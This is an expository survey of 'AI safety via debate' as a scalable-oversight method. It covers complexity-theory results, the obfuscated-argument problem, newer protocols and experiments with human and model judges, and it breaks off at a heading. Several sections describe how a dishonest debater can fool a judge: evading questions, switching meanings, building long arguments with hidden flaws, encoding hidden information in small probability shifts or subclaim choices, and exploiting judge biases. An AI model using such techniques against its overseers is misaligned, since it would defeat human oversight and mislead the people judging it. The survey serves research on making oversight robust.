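Irving and colleagues describe a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which model gave the most useful true information. One model's gain is the other's loss, and neither receives any other reward.

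"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, she would have lost, because Bali was still a good enough reply to Alaska.

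Debate is used only to train the model. After training, the model gives only its opening answer, so users never need to see an argument. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that a single debate transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser argued well.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, each model does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Whether it is true depends on the players and the judge, so Irving and colleagues treat it as something to test in each setting. If one model is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that the other can't refute, so they propose using the same network for both sides. They also suggest letting each side see the other's internal activations, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy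 to refute. The judge must be able to tell who is right once the dispute has narrowed to a small point.

### One path through a million leaves

Imagine a tree with 20 levels of choices between left and right. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, and each leaf is a win for either Alice or Bob. Alice makes the first choice, Bob the second, and so on, so each makes ten. The judge must decide whether Alice can force a win, but has time to look at only one leaf.

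Someone with more time could work backwards from the leaves. Bob makes the last choice, so Alice wins from that point only if both leaves below it are wins for her. One level up, Alice chooses, so she needs only one winning branch. Repeating this up to the top gives the answer, but it can require examining a very large part of the tree.

Alice could also prove her case without an opponent by writing down a complete strategy, with a reply to everything Bob might do. Bob's ten choices can go 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the judge would have to check 1,024 leaves, compared with one in a debate. With perfect play, the debate ends at a winning leaf for Alice if she can force a win and at a winning leaf for Bob if she can't, so that leaf gives the same answer as the whole tree. In a tree with 200 levels, the written strategy would cover about 10³⁰ leaves, while the debate would take 200 choices.

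Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, when there are 82,025. She then has to give the number of primes in each half of the range. The true numbers are 43,390 and 38,635, so to reach her total she has to add one somewhere, perhaps by claiming 38,636 for the upper half. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it in the same way, and they continue until, after 20 halvings, the range contains a single number, which Alice has to call prime although it isn't. The judge has only done 20 additions and tested one number. If Alice had given the right total, all her later figures could have been right too, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

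But Bob has to choose the half with the error every time. If he once picks a half that Alice has counted correctly, everything within it is true and she wins. If he guessed each time, he would find her one false entry in about one debate in a million.

### From NP to PSPACE

To turn this into a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which reads the question q and the statements and returns yes or no. Each additional statement adds a quantifier, as each level of helpers does in recursive reward modelling.

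| What the judge reads | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One argument from Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice's argument and Bob's reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many statements in turn | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice's statement has to hold up against every reply Bob could make. Σ₂P contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

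The last row illustrates the general theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which best play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because it relies on a textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a formula like the one in that row. Alice chooses a value at each ∃, Bob chooses one at each ∀, and H evaluates the result. Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false. Debate under these rules can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program could play out every possible debate in turn, as with turn-limited Go.

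Debaters can also check a long computation by repeatedly halving it. Alice states the result and the state of the computation halfway through, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. A computation of a billion billion steps takes about 60 halvings, after which H checks a single step. This works only if each state is short enough to write down.

It also fails if the steps involve chance. Suppose Alice forecasts a new line's ridership day by day, and each day is equally likely to be good or bad. She could forecast a hundred good days in a row. No single day is implausible, so Bob has no false step to point to, but the chance of the whole sequence is less than one in 10³⁰. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced protocols that allow for chance and require much less computation from the honest side.

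Computer scientists had studied similar games decades earlier. *The Revitalized Relationship Between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP, and PSpace* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) cites a 1990 result that a single prover, answering a judge's random questions, can convince the judge of any true answer in PSPACE. Bob is still useful when the judge is a person, because the proof of that result turns the judge's own checks into algebra. Nobody can do that with a person's opinion of a transit design, but debate needs only the judge's verdict.

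The theorem also doesn't mean that the judge can verify the answer. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger notes that debate reaches only NP if we count just the problems whose answers a polynomial-time judge could check without assuming best play. In the 20-level tree, the judge sees one leaf and has to trust that both players chose well to get there.

### From best play to trained models

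The theorem doesn't cover how the models learn to debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. In its model, the debaters don't know the judge's standard and have to learn it from one verdict per question. The paper constructs problems where opposed debaters never learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

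They also examine what happens when the judge makes errors. For any fixed number d greater than 1, they construct problems where the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. With d = 20 and ten wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, the number of mistakes eventually grows only about as fast as the number of wrong labels. These are worst cases built for a proof, and real questions may lead to fewer mistakes, but they show that a judge who is right nearly all the time may not be good enough.

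Irving and colleagues worried that, during training, two models might both become honest, forget how to expose lies because neither tells any, and then lose for a while to a model that starts lying again. They also worried that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested using majority votes, choosing better judges and training them, but had not tested whether any of this would be enough.

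Debate is also difficult when the evidence comes in many weak pieces. A debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, which keeps the debate short. But suppose an honest case for a transit design rests on ten independent points, each 90% likely to be true. There is about a 65% chance that at least one is false, so the opponent will often have a real flaw to expose. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a point only if the stated confidence is too high. They acknowledge that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

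Sometimes nobody can tell which design is better. The judge would reward a debater for admitting this, but only if it can defend the admission against an opponent who claims to know more. If the judge accepts such admissions too easily, the models will learn to claim ignorance about everything.

### Recognising digits from a few pixels

The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures instead of words. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. Two players saw the whole digit, and the researchers assigned one to be honest and the other to lie. Each player named a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

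The players were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. For every picture, the liar played nine games, one for each wrong digit, and won if it succeeded in at least one. In a second version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
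|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain came from committing to an answer, because a liar who has named a 9 can't switch to a 7 halfway through. Most of the lies that still worked were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The honest player could easily have refuted some of these by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels with ink.

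We can learn little from the experiment about argument in words. A pixel can't be false or ambiguous, and the judge needs no background knowledge to understand it. The debaters weren't trained, so the experiment didn't test whether training leads to honesty. Because the comparison was with random pixels, some of the improvement may come simply from having a player who knows the answer choose informative pixels. Irving and colleagues didn't report how well the judge would do with a single honest player and no opponent.

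Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. Alice might say that a spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, might call it a blade of grass, and Alice could reply that grass would continue above and below. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

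### Debate and amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, and both methods use a tree of questions and subquestions. In HCH, H combines the answers from every branch, while in debate the models follow only the branch they disagree about. Barnes told Filan that this makes debate easier to try out with people, since a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 participants, but a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

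Debate also uses the tree differently from amplification, which uses it to produce an answer. A debater can reach an answer in any way, including by intuition, and the tree matters only when an opponent challenges that answer. Harth pointed out that the debaters, rather than H, then have to find a good way to split the question.

A debate can be much shorter than an amplification tree. Suppose there are 1,000 possible holiday destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. An amplification tree needs about ten levels of comparisons to find the best one. In a debate, Alice names a place and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so two statements are enough. Amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained the model that asks the subquestions to look for inconsistencies in the answers.

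The disadvantage of debate is that the subanswers come from an interested party. In amplification, when H asks a copy what a tunnel will cost, the copy is supposed to have no reason to prefer a high or a low figure. In debate, Alice gives whatever figure helps her win, and only Bob's criticism deters her from giving a false one. With amplification, H can also average several estimates so that one mistake makes little difference, whereas a whole debate may depend on one disputed claim. Barnes thought that false arguments which people find convincing were definitely a problem for debate, but that amplification had a better chance of avoiding them by luck.

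### Cross-examination

In 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles before judges who knew less physics. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

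The team therefore introduced stricter rules. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, and the other may object to any of them. If they disagree about an objection, the next round covers only that objection. The winner of the last round wins the debate.

Someone has to choose which objection to pursue, and the judge doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes told Filan about a later solution, in which a debater can give up a small part of its score to make the choice. Suppose a debater loses one point for each choice it makes and gains 50 for exposing a falsehood. In a tree with 20 levels, an honest debater who makes every choice finishes 30 points ahead, while a dishonest debater who makes every choice against a sound argument finds no falsehood and loses 20 points.

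Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity more of a problem. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part the opponent challenged, and a judge who read only that part wouldn't notice.

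Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. Barnes and Christiano give an example about primes. There are four primes up to 10, but a dishonest debater claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". This counts 5 twice. The honest debater asks a saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. If it says yes, the ranges overlap, so adding the two counts doesn't give the total. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient answer. If it answers at random, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge the contradictory answers.

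Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need, but there would have been far too many. A saved copy commits its debater in much the same way without writing anything down. Using saved copies also extends what debate can do in theory, from PSPACE to the class NEXP, which contains EXP. NEXP resembles NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The saved copy's answers to all possible questions are like a document of that length. Nobody could read it all, but a debater can show the judge the few lines that conflict.

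Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team had to approximate the rule. One approximation relied on debaters agreeing in good faith to replay part of the debate. Barnes and Christiano also expected trouble in training, because a dishonest debater would benefit from giving answers that its own copies can match but its opponent can't predict. They suspected that the resulting game has no stable best strategy, and thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat the method. Cross-examination also requires the honest debater to know what to ask, which it may not if the argument is too long for either side to find the flaw.

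## Arguments whose flaw cannot be found

Cross-examination stopped dishonest debaters from switching between meanings, but OpenAI's physics debates then ran into a problem that the team couldn't fix. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. Only a few are, and the argument is too long for the debaters to find one by checking steps at random. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

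The judge can't reject every argument like this, because a true conclusion may also need a long argument that one mistake would ruin. The dishonest debater can then claim that the argument contains a mistake without saying where. In both cases, one debater trusts a long argument and the other doesn't, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct. It would help if the honest debater could show that its opponent would have found any mistake, but often it can't.

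Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when the best play takes too much computation. The new finding in 2020 was that people could easily create such situations in ordinary language.

### A number that isn't prime

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. One simple test uses the fact that if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 7, 2⁶ is 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1. For 9, 2⁸ is 256, which is 28 × 9 + 4, so 9 can't be prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal that 9 is 3 × 3.

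Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and Bob knows from a test that it isn't. Its smaller factor has at most 309 digits. Alice says that no factor lies in the lower half of that range and that none lies in the upper half. One of these statements is false, and Bob has to choose which to challenge. Alice then splits the half he challenges in the same way. After about a thousand rounds, the range contains a single number. To choose correctly every time, Bob would have to factor RSA-2048. If he guesses, his chance of ending at the factor is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

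Bob can reply that his test shows one of Alice's statements must be wrong. But his test relies on a mathematical proof, and Alice can say that one of the steps in that proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think debate would fail here, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

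### How debaters built such arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To construct one, the debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should strongly support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends it with another subclaim of the same kind, and so on.

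If the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten such independent subclaims, the chance that all ten are true is less than one in a thousand. The debater can therefore be almost sure that at least one is false, without knowing which. Once the argument includes enough false assumptions, a false answer is easy to defend.

The honest arguments weren't much simpler. Two of them had around 30 subclaims each when less than half of the argument had been worked out. At the end points, the debaters disagreed at most about whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

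The honest debater may only be able to give probabilities, so the team also had to decide how to score them. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98%, and the other says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. The team instead used a rule that gives accurate probabilities the best average score. One such rule scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The honest debater then averages about −0.10 and the overconfident one about −0.18. Such a rule rewards good estimates, but it doesn't help anyone find the wrong step in an argument.

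### The limit on debate and amplification

The theorems showing that debate can solve problems in PSPACE and NEXP assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. With unlimited power, Bob could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater's power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can solve only problems in a class called MA, which resembles NP except that the checker may use random numbers.

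This removes much of debate's advantage. If the debaters have enough computing power to check that many steps, they can write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a person can check every line.

Long arguments that still hold despite a few errors are an exception. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 at random. If one wrong step is enough to ruin the argument, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If ruining it takes 100 wrong steps, the judge has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. The protocols of 2025 and 2026 use this difference.

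Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short enough or robust enough to check in this way. An expert can be rightly 90% confident of an answer without being able to write a case that a layperson could check step by step. Both the expert and a trained model may rely on concepts learned from many examples. A model might correctly predict that a transit design will cause overcrowding, but the only argument a planner could follow might be so long that the model itself couldn't find a mistake in it.

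Amplification has the same problem, even without an opponent. Suppose H tries to find out whether a number is prime by asking copies of X whether each of millions of ranges contains a factor. Every copy answers no. Almost all of them are right, so X looks nearly perfect on these questions, but H wrongly concludes that the number is prime. The ideal tree would find the factor, but a trained model can't search that far.

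Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Alternatively, researchers could look for reasons to trust what a model has learned from data, even if debate doesn't verify each of its answers.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, avoids the search for a flaw by making Alice show all her steps. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version for computations that involve chance or uncertain human judgments:

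1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is 1, given the earlier results.
2. Each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1. The program adds them and drops any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If this is no greater than Alice's probability, the result is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Bob may object at any step. The judge then samples that step many times, and Alice loses if her probability was too far off. Otherwise Bob loses.
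4. If Bob never objects, the final result decides the debate.

Alice can no longer forecast a hundred good days of ridership in a row, because she doesn't choose the results. Bob doesn't have to guess where an error is, because he can check each step as it appears. If Alice's claim is true, she has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time whatever Bob does, and both debaters need only polynomial time.

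The drawback is that someone has to write out the entire argument in a form a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The judge examines only one step, but that can still require many human judgments. The number of samples is 192d² log 100, where d is about 150K and K measures how much small errors in the judgments can change the answer. Even when K is 1, this is tens of millions of samples. The number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which is what matters for the proof, but no developer could ask people for so many judgments on a single step.

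### Probabilities instead of a search

In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short path through the argument but change what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and everyone knows the rule for combining their answers. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Alice then chooses the subclaim on which the debate continues and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

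Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses points if she gets it wrong. In every round before the last, the protocol has no correct answer to use, so it compares Bob's probability for a claim with the result implied by his probabilities for the subclaims. In the last round, it compares his probability with the human judge's verdict.

Suppose Alice again claims that a number is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one range contains a factor, but he doesn't know which one. He says that exactly one of Alice's ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice can pick a range and say that 90% is too low. If she doesn't know where the factor is, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and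 loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She would have to find the factor to do better, whereas in the older debate Bob had to find it to win.

### One round with numbers

Suppose the question is whether most of 12 studies support a drug. Eight do, and the judge can check any one study. If two of the eight turned out to be flawed, only six would be left, which is not a majority.

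Alice honestly answers yes. With one round before the judge's decision, she can earn points in three places:

- **Opening answer.** She gets 1/16 of a point multiplied, on average, by the probability Bob gives to her answer.
- **Consistency check.** She gets a quarter of the gap between Bob's opening probability and the probability implied by his estimates for the studies.
- **Judge's decision.** She gets the full gap between Bob's probability for one study and the judge's verdict on it.

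Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The table shows her average gains for three ways Bob might play.

| Bob's play | Opening answer | Consistency check | Judge's decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 100% and rates the studies correctly | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 20%, then rates the studies correctly | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Says 20%, then gives each supporting study 80% | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

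In the second row, Bob's ratings imply that the answer is certainly yes, so Alice earns a quarter of the gap between 1 and 0.2. In the third row, Bob stays consistent by saying there is an 80% chance that two of the eight studies are flawed, with every pair equally likely. Each study then has a 20% chance of being flawed and an 80% chance of supporting the drug. Alice chooses one study and says that Bob's 80% chance of support is too low, and the judge confirms that the study supports the drug.

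Bob therefore loses least by telling the truth. If Alice had dishonestly answered no, a truthful Bob would have given her answer a probability of zero and rated every study correctly, so she would have earned at best nothing, compared with 0.0625 for the honest answer.

The scheme works less well for an argument with 100 steps that must all be correct. Suppose every step is correct and Alice honestly says so. Bob can consistently give her conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99%, by claiming that exactly one step is wrong. Alice chooses a step and the judge confirms it, but she earns only 0.01. Bob loses less this way than by telling the truth, so he has a reason to reject a correct proof. His estimates look like the ones he would give for an obfuscated argument with one hidden error.

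### Stability and its price

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This bound must hold however the errors depend on one another. For the 12 studies, ρ is 4, since a 20% chance of error in each supporting study can overturn the majority at most 80% of the time. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. The first version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

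The theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim and splits the question in a stable way, she can get an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after d rounds by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she often lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that, using computation comparable to hers. The second part doesn't require a stable argument, so the protocol still doesn't reward false answers when only an unstable argument is available, though it may reject true ones.

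"Comparable" includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With 12 subclaims, the factor is about 69 billion, so the splits have to be small. The proof also constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers. Nobody has those answers in practice, so developers would have to hope that training produces a usable Bob another way.

The result also depends on Alice settling on a strategy before Bob finds the best response to it. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

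They suggest that future protocols could treat different kinds of claims separately. Mathematical subclaims are usually unstable, so debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for those and probabilities for scientific claims supported by many studies. Nobody knows how many important questions would then have stable arguments.

### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge can decide.

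Suppose only six of the 12 studies support the drug, but Alice says that eight do. At least two of her eight claims must be false. If Bob picks one of the eight at random, he has at least a one in four chance of exposing her, even if he knows nothing about the studies. If Alice instead says that seven support the drug, an error in any one of those seven claims would overturn the majority, so the sensitivity is 7, and she loses if the limit is 4.

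The chances from each level multiply. With a limit of 4 and three levels, a false answer has at least a 1 in 64 chance of being exposed in each debate, so running 293 debates would expose it with 99% probability. By comparison, a three-level tree with 12 subclaims per split would have 1,728 end points to check. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate.

Following the rules honestly is now a dominant strategy for each player, meaning it is the best strategy whatever the other does. This is a stronger guarantee than a Stackelberg equilibrium. It also holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to reach in training.

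However, their protocol doesn't handle any new kinds of problems. Alice still has to know the answers to her subclaims, and people have to be able to confirm that she has split the question validly. Li and colleagues also prove that if the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that can only ask the judge questions needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments. For two levels of 100 steps that must all be correct, that is about 10,000 judgments, as many as checking everything. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help.

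To do better, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how the judge reaches a verdict. The single-prover proofs for PSPACE do this, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that the technique could work for human judgment. They also describe a 2026 method by Chen, Kalai and Xi that needs only one prover. It works if the computation can tolerate a small fraction of wrong judgments, or if the judgments have a suitable algebraic structure.

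### Barnes's reaction

When the 2025 version of the prover-estimator debate paper appeared, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on decomposition. She also found the title a bit misleading, although the 2026 revision kept it.

Another participant asked Barnes whether she had already understood that the problem threatens only an honest debater's ability to win with a true answer, and suggested that even if she had, the result might be significant news to others who knew about obfuscated arguments. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. The problem in 2020 was to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from that post.

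Barnes still hoped that the problem might rarely come up in practice, or that a protocol might recognise when debaters have a quick way to find the faulty part of an argument. In the prime number example, mathematicians can quickly check whether a step in the proof of the test is correct, but they have no quick way to find the factor. A protocol that recognised this difference could accept some honest arguments that stability excludes.

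Another reply argued that language models already seem to carry skills over from checkable questions to looser ones, so the practical question is how much debate training costs and how much more reliable it makes them. One suggested test asks whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't clear what would count as many independent pieces of evidence in such a case.

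The lower bound from October 2026 supports Barnes's view. Prover-estimator debate is an advance for questions with plenty of overlapping evidence, but no set of rules will extend it to fragile arguments as long as the judge can only answer questions.

### Training small models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

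Training ran for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator in every round and the prover in every fifth. The estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer, counted as 0 or 1. An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

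Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee that ordinary training will find the intended strategies. They consider the failure structural, not merely a result of using small models. Their experiment shows that the protocol doesn't work automatically, but the prover couldn't write relevant subclaims, which makes it a poor test of the protocol's incentives. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws. The estimator learned from correct labels for its subclaims, whereas the theoretical protocol brings in the judge only at the end. Stronger models might succeed, or might fail for quite different reasons.

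In an example from Lechner and colleagues, training can fail or succeed depending on Bob's goal. Alice and Bob debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and Alice can use one of two arguments. One settles the question whatever Bob replies, but if she uses the other, the judge accepts Bob's reply. Alice doesn't know which is which, so she picks a combination of answer and argument at random and keeps it until she loses.

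Alice has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the argument that leaves the verdict to Bob. If Bob agrees with her, she wins and repeats the mistake forever. Under the usual goal, Bob is judged by his worst case, in which he loses every debate anyway, so he has no reason to behave differently. If he is instead judged by how many winnable debates he loses, he challenges Alice every time, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. The theorems about debate don't reveal this difference because they assume that both players already know how the judge decides.

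### Correct verdicts and misleading evidence

Debate can also affect the judge in undesirable ways even when the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually win honestly in several ways, by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in. Suppose Alice correctly argues that one transit design is cheaper, but takes all her examples from failed projects by a rival company. The judge may reach the right verdict on the design and still form an unfair opinion of the company.

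They show a related effect mathematically in doubly-efficient debate. Because the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities, she can shift them slightly to convey information unrelated to the question. Each shift is too small to lose her the debate, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking groups of rounds for errors in a consistent direction. This makes the strategy harder but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't control how a debater frames true evidence in ordinary language.

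### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for a system trained with debate. They judged that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers would need much better ones before relying on it.

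A theorem about debate can supply only part of a safety case. Developers would also need evidence that training had produced the strategies the theorem describes. In principle, Alice's average reward could provide this evidence, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it falls below a known threshold if training fails. But a high reward could also mean that Bob is too weak to find the flaws in her arguments. The Brown-Cohen theorem lets Bob use Alice's abilities, so a Bob who lacks her knowledge may not be able to defend himself against her arguments.

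Developers would also have to show that the questions that matter have stable arguments, and that the model can answer the subclaims. They would need a reason to expect the model to be as honest in deployment, when it gives only its opening answer and no opponent responds. A guarantee that holds on average over training questions might not be enough if rare wrong answers could cause serious harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a debater might hide information in its choice of subclaims.

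Finally, the theorems assume that the judge's answers are correct. In the discussion of the 2025 protocol, a reader asked what would happen if people always found negative-sounding claims improbable and positive-sounding ones probable. Alice could word her subclaims to exploit this bias. Bob could try to predict the judge's biased answers, but these might contradict one another, and Alice could then gain points from the inconsistency.

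Irving replied that whether training with debate would produce the answers a judge would reach by examining every branch of the argument, mistakes included, is a separate question from whether those answers would be safe. Systematic bias can make them unsafe whether or not debate training would produce them. Irving thought that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias, but called the problem a big issue, especially since many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to automate safety research.

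## Experiments with debate

The theorems about debate assume that the judge answers small questions correctly and that the debaters play well. Since 2022, researchers have tested how people and language models perform in these roles. The early experiments measured whether a debate helps a judge choose the right answer. Several experiments from 2026 train a model through debate, as Irving and colleagues intended, and measure whether the model's own answers improve.

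### Stories the judge has not read

Most experiments up to 2024 used questions about short stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual set-up. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both can show the judge certified quotations from the story. A judge who guesses is right half the time. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single debater argues for an answer that is wrong in half the cases.

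Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly help human judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with stronger human debaters. Their judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, but debates between copies of GPT-4 showed no such advantage. Khan and colleagues (2024) also used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments, and language model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive.

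In the same year, a team at Google DeepMind added tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

Researchers at Anthropic tried training models to debate in 2023, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, again with questions about stories.

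### What a hidden text adds

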